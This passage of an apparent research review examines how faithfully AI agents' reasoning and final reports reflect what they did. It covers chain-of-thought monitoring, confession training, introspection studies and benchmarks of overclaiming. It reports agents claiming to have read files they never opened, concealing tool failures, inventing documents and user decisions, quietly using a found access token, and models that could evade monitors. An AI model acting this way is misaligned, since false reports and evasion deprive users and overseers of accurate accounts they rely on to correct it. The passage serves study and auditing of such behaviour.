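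There is also evidence that reasoning text can affect what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes tests on small models that had to move a file while respecting a lock. When the lock had switched from one file to another and Qwen3-8B wrote no reasoning, it usually acted on the outdated information, moving the locked file 17 times and the unlocked one 4 times. When it wrote its own reasoning, it moved the locked file 4 times and the unlocked one 37 times. When the researchers swapped in reasoning that contradicted the history, the action tended to follow the reasoning.

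Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated two steps that are easy to confuse, using agents that played poker. The first is whether the agent's decision follows from its stated reasoning, and the second is whether the agent carries out that decision. The second step was very reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its announced decision 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. (A cruder measurement, which searched the text for phrases like "should raise", had put the mismatch at 22–26% for two models, largely because it picked up options that the agent had considered and rejected.)

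The first step was weaker. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the chance it needed to break even at 0.167. It restated a rule to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the break-even chance by more than 0.05. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is above 0.217, but Haiku announced a call and cited the hand's marginal strength. A third of the errors that Wang could classify were of this type, and in almost all of those the action was more cautious than the rule required. An auditor who saw only the rule and the action would assume that the rule had produced the action.

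Reasoning text can also mislead a reader who sees it without the rest of the trace. In tests reported in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet often departed from a source document after arguing that the source was misinformation. This looks responsible to a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o's reasoning more often discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure.

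Models can do some of their reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one task rose from 45.8% to 57.0% when researchers gave it filler tokens, which carry no content. These tokens helped the model, but reading them does not reveal what it computed.

How much a model's reasoning text reveals beyond its visible behaviour depends on the case and the reader. Gema and colleagues asked a monitoring model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random tailored case above a random untailored one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. With the reasoning text, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. The text added at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the cue came from a tool. It helped a weaker monitor,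 GPT-4o-mini, slightly more, and did so for both kinds of cue. In these tests the answer itself often revealed the preference, so reasoning text may help more when the action looks innocent.

Developers' own assessments differ from model to model. Anthropic describes the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in September 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is roughly how far the reasoning text helps a monitor to detect misbehaviour. In its safety overview, OpenAI accepts that models such as Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than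 GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. A firm that has found one model's reasoning text useful would therefore have to test the new model's after an upgrade.

### Training a model to confess

A developer can train a model to report problems directly rather than rely on its reasoning text to reveal them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether the answer complied with each, and notes any uncertainties. During training, the answer earns rewards for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, while a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the answer's reward, so hiding a violation would not protect that reward.

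In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its 11-word opening sentence "(12)" and kept labelling sentences with the required numbers. In its confession, it reported that it had not complied.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well, but an auditor needs to know the share of violations that went unconfessed. If the model broke instructions in half of the cases, it would have concealed or overlooked 8.8% of its violations (4.4 ÷ 50). If it broke them in only a tenth, that share would be 44%.

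OpenAI attributes nearly all the misses to ambiguous instructions or to the model not realising that it had made a mistake. If that is right, the model was rarely hiding its mistakes on purpose, but its account still doesn't help an auditor find them. The training also works without labels showing whether the model complied. It depends on a truthful account being easier to write than a fabricated one that would convince the judge. An auditor would rather check an agent's account of its actions against a log.

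A confession also doesn't fully explain why a model acted as it did. It covers whether the model's last answer met its instructions, while OpenAI leaves the explanation of how the model reached that answer to the reasoning text. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did the training on a relatively small scale.

### Whether a model can observe itself

Explanations would deserve more trust if models had some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access with a method called concept injection. Models process text as numbers called activations, and a particular pattern in them can represent a concept. Lindsey added such patterns to the models' activations and asked the models what they noticed. Because he had chosen the concept, he could tell a correct report from an invented one. In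 some scenarios the models detected and named the concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally performed best.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that such conclusions are premature. On its account, a model's report shows privileged access to its internal states only if nobody could have produced the report from the input alone. The paper re-examines one type of test in which models predict labels derived from their own internal states, and finds that simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In another type, models could not reliably tell tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the input, so they may only have detected that something was odd.

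*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents contrary evidence from experiments in which changing the models' internal states, while keeping the visible text fixed, also changed their reports. An October overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the results on privileged access as mixed. It also cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which people confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices.

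Even if the favourable reading is right, noticing a planted concept is much simpler than explaining why a forty-step run ended with a payment to the wrong supplier.

### Explaining a run without asking the model

Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each part of an input contributed to one output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with diagnosis from traces. Attribution worked well on a simple program that sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT. When the researchers altered the adverts, the ranking of influential words stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order.

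They then collected traces from agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the task had succeeded and flagged six kinds of fault. One was inconsistent state tracking, where the agent's picture of the situation no longer matches the facts. This flag appeared in 53% of failed airline runs and 19% of successful ones. Airline runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the rest.

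To include attribution in the comparison, the researchers trained a small statistical model to predict success from the six flags and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked which faults mattered most across all the runs, but it could not locate the step where a particular run went wrong, whereas the judge's flags could be traced to steps.

The samples are small, and the airline counts don't quite agree. The percentages fit 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper's performance figures give 22 failures and 28 successes. Only two web tasks succeeded, too few to support much of a conclusion. The comparison was also uneven, because SHAP explained the small statistical model, not the agent. Still, it seems right that an auditor can check a diagnosis that cites a step in the trace, though the diagnosis doesn't explain why the agent lost track at that step.

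Rerunning an agent with changed evidence is a more direct way to test whether its stated reasons are the real ones. In the experiments in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), tool-using agents sometimes acted even when decisive evidence was withheld. A conflicting claim from the requester affected them more than missing evidence did. If an agent cites a document as its reason but repeatedly does the same thing when rerun without it, the document was not necessary for the action.

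### What an omitted cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any short explanation has to compress an enormous computation, but it may still be accurate about the part it covers. On three small models, the cue test classed as unfaithful at least 80% of the cases where the cue influenced the answer. Other tests check whether the answer changes when researchers remove the reasoning text or make the model unlearn a step of it. These tests often counted the same texts as faithful, including more than half of them in some models.

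They also let the models try repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one reasoning text mentioned the professor's opinion was close to 90% for one model. More attempts barely helped when the cue was a data tag or a pattern of black squares. This supports their objection for some cues, but an auditor still could not rely on the explanations. A model that mentions a cue 13% of the time has a 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. The auditor would typically have about two explanations that mentioned the professor's opinion and 14 that did not, and could not tell which to believe. An explanation can also be accurate in every sentence and still omit the cause in dispute.

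*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted cues. For instance, models gave the same answer to two questions that logically required opposite answers, and changed their argument to fit.

Failing a cue test shows that the explanation omitted a known influence, but passing does not show that the explanation is complete. In the example of the four cities, the model might acknowledge the professor without mentioning that it also favoured New York because of its place in the list. The test would miss this second influence because nobody had varied the order. In a live run, nobody has planted a cue, so the auditor has to guess which influence to look for before rerunning the agent without it.

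## Experiments comparing agents' final reports with their actions

Researchers can establish whether an agent read a file much more easily than why it read it. If it did, the trace contains a tool call that returned the file's text. If the agent reports a refund, researchers can check the shop's database for it. Tests of reported actions therefore don't require planting a cause in the prompt. Researchers let the agent work, then compare its final report with its recorded tool calls or with the end state of the system it worked on.

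An agent's report can match its actions but not the result the customer wanted. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong booking and reports that it cancelled a booking, the report is accurate, but the customer still has the booking they wanted to cancel.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents long file-review jobs that they could have finished. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100), a pre-release check of a payments service (221), a review of a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog (519). The researchers planted between one and four defects in each. Every scenario fitted into each proprietary model's context window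 (the amount of text it can take in at once), so those models did not have to skip files for lack of room. In the prompts, the researchers put no pressure on the agents and asked them to report how they had scoped their reviews.

Eight proprietary models ran in their vendors' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except for the three code scenarios that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

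A program used the transcript to identify which files the agent had touched. It counted a file as touched if a tool result contained at least one line that appeared in no other file in the scenario. A single such line returned by a search was enough, but a filename in a directory listing was not. Anything read by a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job for the first, also counted.

If the agent had left any file untouched, a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final report and the list of touched and untouched files, then chose one of three classes.

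| Class | Meaning | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | The program found a line from every file | 366 | |
| Admission | The agent disclosed that its coverage was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
| Omission | The agent did not disclose the gap, but did not claim full coverage either | 213 | 27.5% |
| Overclaim | The agent claimed to have read files that it had not touched | 409 | 52.8% |

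The agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Smyth and colleagues call a report on such a run misleading if it contains an overclaim or an omission, and 80.4% of these reports were misleading. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The kind of misleading report also varied by model. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and did not mention the untouched files in 54. Opus 5 overclaimed in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the untouched files in the rest.

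Some overclaims were much larger than others. In one run, Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 modules and reported that it had read them all, "not a sample". In another, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full.

At most 47% of the claims of full coverage could be true, because there were 775 such claims and only 366 complete runs. The standard for a true claim was very low. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines, and its report of having read them all did not count as an overclaim. Only 19.3% of runs read every line that the program could measure.

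Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file, or about 1.8 times the rate. The likely cause is the unread text, not the false claim. When all the lines needed to identify a defect had reached the agent, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, and otherwise 1.8%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. (These rates pool scenarios whose defects differ in difficulty, so the 1.8 is only a rough guide.)

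A log of tool calls cannot verify everything in an agent's report. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form, then reported that it had checked the argument line by line and found every step justified, although the flawed step was the only one without a justification. A log would confirm that the model had opened the file, but not whether it had checked the proof.

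The model judge sorted the reports into the three classes, but the coverage figures don't depend on it. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were between overclaim and omission, so the overall rate of misleading reports barely changed. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be wrong. Some omission verdicts are also debatable. For example, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. Whether that is misleading depends on what the reader thinks "compiled" implies.

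A more serious limitation is that all five scenarios belong to one family of tasks. The researchers chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The 80.4% figure is therefore not an estimate for agents' work in general.

### Delegation and training

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to use subagents in half the runs and forbade it in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that the agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

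The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. Misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183, because there were fewer incomplete reviews to misreport. A user would therefore receive fewer misleading reports from agents that delegate, but an auditor who already knows that a review was incomplete should expect such an agent to be less open about it than one that doesn't delegate.

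Delegation also means that the main agent reports some work secondhand. In a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

In April 2025, well before these experiments, the research organisation Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed actions it had never taken. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed these false claims to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, but 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. They may have learned to admit that a task is impossible but not that they had stopped early, though OverclaimBench does not test this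 explanation.

### Tasks that fail

Other researchers have given agents impossible tasks, so any report of success must be false. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks around obstacles such as a broken file reader, an irrelevant file or a document that did not exist online. They score each task 1 for success and 0 for failure, and count an agent as deceptive, regardless of intent, when its final report would earn a higher score than its trace.

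When the file reader was broken, agents left the failure unreported in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi-K2) of cases. In another set of tasks, the agent could not open the requested file but could open a similarly named decoy next to it. GLM-4.5 used the decoy without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents that could not download a document wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name.

The 11 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them, GPT-5, also judged the answers. Some tasks required a strict format such as multiple choice, which leaves little room to report a problem. Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made concealment much more common.

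*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports lower rates. After a tool failed, agents invented a value or an excuse in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and adding one sentence to the prompt, naming a failure state, reduced dishonesty by about a factor of ten. Guo and colleagues had only limited success with prompts, although their broken tools returned error messages. The newer experiment's models or tasks may explain the difference. Either way, a firm can make its tools report failures clearly with little effort.

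*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the end state of the system. The main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a public benchmark, with agents from eight model families. In 1,730 of them, the database did not end up as the task required. The agent claimed success in 616 of these failures (35.6%). In 753 it acknowledged that it had not completed the task, and the other 361 were ambiguous.

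The rate was 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check the result. Advani suggests that independent verification discourages false claims, but notes that one such setting cannot establish the cause.

Some of the 616 messages may have accurately described what the agent did. The label required only confident completion language and a wrong end state, so a truthful report of making the wrong change would also count.

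Advani also tested whether other models could detect false success by reading the conversation. None of the five models scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, and guessing scores 0.5. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. A firm could use such a classifier to choose cases for review, but it would still need to check the database to find out whether the refund went through.

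### Experiments with few false reports

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents short tasks in small repositories and checked the results with hidden tests. The agents claimed completion in 209 of 504 steps. Dhuri counts 11 of these claims as overclaims because fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. A separate set of tasks produced two more confirmed overclaims, for a total of 13.

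All 11 came from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, when the repository contained a particular rules file. One rule required callers to supply a unique key with certain requests so that the program would not process the same request twice. Codex applied this rule to requests that the task had not said needed a key, so the hidden tests failed. Codex reported that its own tests passed, and they had. Under OverclaimBench's definition, these 11 would probably not be overclaims, because Codex had done the work it described. Dhuri could also read the commands that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran in their transcripts, which showed that the agent had run the tests before its final message in all 288 steps.

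In nine runs of the same experiments, however, OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used an access token that it had found in the repository and did not need for the task. In three of those runs, its final message did not mention using the token.

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on short coding tasks, with three runs per scenario. Each work scenario offered a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, though Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Parikh also compared final messages with command logs, looking for agents that claimed passing tests without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and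 Claude Code in 2, but most combinations never did. With so few runs, a combination that never misreported may still do so occasionally.

### Why the rates differ

| Experiment | Task | What counts as a false report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Long file reviews | A claim to have read untouched files | 52.8% of incomplete runs, 35.9% of all runs |
| Guo and colleagues | Reading a file with a broken tool | No mention of the failure | 27.5–97.5%, depending on the model |
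| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | Tasks in which a tool fails | An invented value or excuse | 10–25%, depending on the prompt |
| Advani | Customer service | A claim of success when the database shows failure | 35.6% of failed runs, 6.2% of all runs |
| Dhuri | Small coding tasks | A claim of completion when under half of the hidden tests pass | 5.3% of completion claims |
| Parikh | Short coding tasks | A shortcut reported as a finished job | None in 12 runs for most combinations |

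The reported rates differ partly because the researchers used different denominators. Advani's rate is 35.6% of failed conversations but 6.2% of all conversations. An auditor who picks a report at random needs the 6.2% figure, while one who already knows that the task failed needs the 35.6% figure. The rates also depend on which reporting failures are counted. In OverclaimBench, adding omissions to overclaims raises the rate among incomplete runs from 52.8% to 80.4%.

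The length of the task probably matters too. An agent can run a small test suite with one command, so it gains little by pretending. It saves many more steps by falsely claiming to have read 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues offer a similar explanation. But none of these experiments varied length while keeping everything else fixed, and Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. A short task therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate report. The low rates come from coding tasks in which the agent could quickly check its own work.

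### Whether admissions deserve more weight

In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build, extend or tune other agents to a customer's specification. The researchers compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with their recorded actions, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received. This evidence contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

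In several of the nine, the agent described work on a version other than the one it delivered. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A log entry showing a successful test would reveal this only if it also identified the version tested. The agents that the builders delivered had similar problems. In 13 of 33 deliveries that extended an existing product, there was at least one case where the delivered agent reported outcomes that contradicted its own logs or the state of the system.

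The asymmetry is plausible because an agent that earns rewards for apparent success has little to gain by inventing a failure. But 21 admissions is a small sample. If one admission in ten were false, there would still be an 11% chance of finding no false ones (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). AI also proposed the labels, which the researchers then reviewed. Even unflattering details can be wrong. In one of the nine contradicted reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stated that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

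OverclaimBench cannot be used to measure how often agents falsely admit to leaving work incomplete. The judge assessed only incomplete runs, so every admission it identified was correct in that respect. The figures would not include an agent that had touched every file but reported a gap.

Training can also weaken the asymmetry. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess sometimes confessed to errors it had not made. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports results from five tests for hallucination, meaning invented facts. The model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases and confessed without having hallucinated in 11%, so about 22% of its confessions were false (11 ÷ 50.2). It hallucinated without confessing in 2.9% of cases and correctly reported no problem in 42.2%, so about 6% of its clean reports were false (2.9 ÷ 45.1). These tests covered factual answers rather than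 actions, but this model's confessions were less reliable than its clean reports.

An auditor should give an agent's admission of a gap more weight than its claim of success only if the agent's past admissions have proved reliable. Any admission is still worth checking, because it may reveal work that nobody did, and a false one wastes only some checking time. But an admission of one gap does not show that the rest of the work is sound. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 disclosed which groups of files it had read in full and which it had only searched. It had opened the file containing the planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm, but did not report the defect.

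## Studies of agents' reports in real coding sessions

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks, sometimes because those tasks provoked false reports. Sessions in which programmers use agents for their own work give a better idea of what agents normally tell users. These sessions are harder to score because nobody has planted a defect or written hidden tests, so researchers have to work from the session log and what the user wrote next.

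*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of real coding sessions from public GitHub repositories. The developers had installed a free tool from Entire.io that saves each session's transcript and links it to the code the developer kept. A transcript contains the user's prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and, in some sessions, the reasoning text. The first release, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions, and by September the collection had almost 18,000.

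Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew two separate samples from this collection. They studied how reports go wrong using reports that agents later retracted, and how often reports go wrong using randomly chosen ones. Their "work report" is an agent's account of its work at any point in the conversation. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so an unfaithful claim may still be true.

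### Reports that agents took back

Yang and colleagues drew their first sample from 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They kept a case only if a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem, which left 395 claims from 297 cases.

Besides considering the admissions, the researchers compared each claim with the session's records. They could not settle 56 claims this way. They sorted the other 339 into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

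| Category | Share of claims | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | A fix ensured that database tables would exist | The setup routine discarded every SQL statement |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A code check came back "All clean" | The agent had kept only a line showing that the check ran |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A particular audio component caused the silence | No test had isolated that component |
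| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) | The pull request had merged over an hour before the agent made the fix |

In the database case, a user's program kept failing because tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user objected. The routine discarded any block of SQL (the language of database commands) that began with a comment, and every block did.

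The agent had made the edit, and a log of its tool calls would show it. To discover that the claim was false, someone had to restart the server or read the routine closely. Some of the other overstated successes also involved real work. In 110 of the 339 claims, the agent reported something as complete when a required part was missing or still wrong. In 71 it promised behaviour under conditions that the code did not handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. Only 13 claims misreported whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. A bare list of actions would probably have exposed few of these false claims.

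Evidence about the wrong version of the code can be misleading. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but the result was for an older version, and the new build had not yet started.

In the audio case, an assessment the agent had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component produced a silent stream. The agent's replacement code built successfully, but this did not show what had caused the silence. Yang and colleagues found 25 claims in which an agent presented an unproven cause as established.

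Studies of real coding sessions suggest that agents should report what they checked, under which conditions, and what remains unchecked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in, then assured the user that it should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. The agent could have reported that the standalone test passed and that nobody had tried the plugin in the real program.

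Handling a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. The times exclude the gap between the agent's reply and the user's next message, so they don't measure the user's labour. Both the turns and the times include repairs. The missing tables would have needed fixing even if the agent had described its work accurately, so the false report did not cause all the extra turns and time.

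Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely with the broken software rather than the report.

### How often reports contain an unfaithful claim

For the second sample, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and sought one report from each. They were left with 435 reports after excluding 33 sessions that yielded none, 16 reports that were not about work on a task, and 16 more for which they could not decide whether they were. One researcher compared the claims in these reports with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. A report could count as unfaithful even if the user had never complained.

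Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The true share in this sample could be higher, because the researchers left claims unresolved when evidence was missing but still counted those reports in the total. Unfaithful claims include unsupported ones as well as false ones, so 37.24% is not the share of reports containing a falsehood.

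Many of these claims do little harm. For example, one agent added four to-do files to the existing six, then reported a total of 14 instead of ten. Transluce's *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026) applied a much stricter standard and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A misleading claim counted as severe if it had serious consequences, as when it hid that untested code had gone live, or if it was flagrant, as when the agent invented a test result. Honest mistakes did not count as flagrant.

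In one flagrant case, an agent asked the user 16 questions through a broken tool that returned an empty answer each time. The agent still attributed specific choices to the user and saved them in a file that later agents were supposed to treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from. An auditor who relied on that file would have found a detailed record of decisions the user never made.

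### A detector that reads the trace

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives the complete report and the relevant part of the trace from before the report. It doesn't see later complaints, admissions or repairs.
2. It picks out the claims that it can check.
3. It compares each claim with the records, looking for the kinds of error found in the first sample. For example, it checks whether a test result covers everything that the agent reported as finished.
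4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. When it flagged a claim as unfaithful, the human annotation agreed 90.93% of the time (its precision). It flagged 86.98% of all the claims that the annotators had labelled unfaithful (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

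2 × 0.9093 × 0.8698 ÷ (0.9093 + 0.8698) ≈ 0.889

The corresponding score for faithful claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, (88.91 + 97.21) ÷ 2 = 93.06%.

The percentages are consistent with 484 unfaithful claims, about a fifth of those tested. If that total is right, the detector caught 421 unfaithful claims, missed 63 and wrongly flagged 42 faithful ones. About 3% of the claims it did not flag would be unfaithful.

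For the baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and traces and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It reached a macro-F1 of 80.42%, and its percentages are consistent with 289 unfaithful claims caught and 78 false alarms. Both methods could read the trace, so FaithDetector's advantage of about 13 points comes from its more structured procedure.

Nobody tested a version that was given only the report, but the third step would be impossible without the trace. In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the saved code used a "Load more" button. The report would have read the same if it had been true, and the detector caught the error because it had access to the code. FaithDetector can save an auditor a lot of reading, but it works by searching the records,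 so the firm still has to keep them.

The detector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim, since the command normally creates that file and had succeeded.

The 93.06% measures how often the detector agreed with annotators who read the same records. If an action is missing from those records, both may get it wrong, so the completeness of session logs needs to be tested separately. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

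### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues studied a larger collection of 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat and 14,789 that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory. They looked for misalignment, which they defined as a breakdown that became visible when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that had enough support in the conversation. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

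Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violations of the developer's explicit constraints (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a feature was finished and working. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

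This 22.58% and Yang and colleagues' 37.24% can both describe the same agents, because they measure different things. The first is the share of developers' objections that concerned self-reporting, and the second is the share of reports that contained an unfaithful claim, whether or not anyone objected. Suppose that 37 of 100 reports contain an unfaithful claim, and that users object to 10 of those and object 34 times to other things, such as bad code. Self-reporting then accounts for 10 of 44 objections, or about 23%.

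Self-reporting's share of objections can also rise without the reports getting worse. In the example, if the agents' code improves and the other objections fall from 34 to 17, self-reporting rises to 10 of 27 objections, or 37%. Tang and colleagues found that self-reporting's share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while misalignment as a whole became less frequent. But the increase was not statistically significant when code-editor and command-line sessions were analyzed separately. Command-line sessions had a higher share of self-reporting problems and became more common later in the period, which may explain part of the increase.

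Agents rarely correct themselves unprompted. Of the 1,504 episodes across all kinds of misalignment that had a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3% and only after the developer pushed back in 91%.

### What the session logs leave out

Tang and colleagues' figures leave out false claims that developers didn't notice or quietly fixed. Yang and colleagues' random sample avoids this problem when estimating how often reports go wrong, but their four categories come entirely from claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong. Users are much less likely to notice that an agent skipped a file than that a page still doesn't work, which may be one reason why so few of the classified claims concerned actions. Users also have little reason to challenge an agent for understating its success, so the selection favours claims that overstate it.

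Some accusations can't be settled from a log. In 35.68% (about 4,900) of the candidate episodes that Tang and colleagues rejected, the agent was accused of not doing something that could have been done outside the recorded chat. Yang and colleagues left 56 claims unclassified because they lacked decisive records. In Zhao's terms, these claims are undecidable, and asking the agent again would not supply the missing record.

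The users may not be typical either. They are early adopters who work on public code and agreed to share their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions in the September release come from Entire's own repository. If a user abandons an agent's work, the session isn't collected, so the worst failures may be missing. Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code users interrupted or pushed back on the agent in about half of their prompts. People who supervise their agents less closely would presumably catch fewer false reports. None of these sessions comes from a company's private code, and the studies don't cover agents that send mail or move money.

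### Comparison with the experiments

In real sessions, as in most of the laboratory results, agents often report more success than their records support. The percentages are not comparable, though. OverclaimBench's rate of 35.9% of all runs is close to 37.24%, but Smyth and colleagues counted only false claims to have read files, while Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim about the work.

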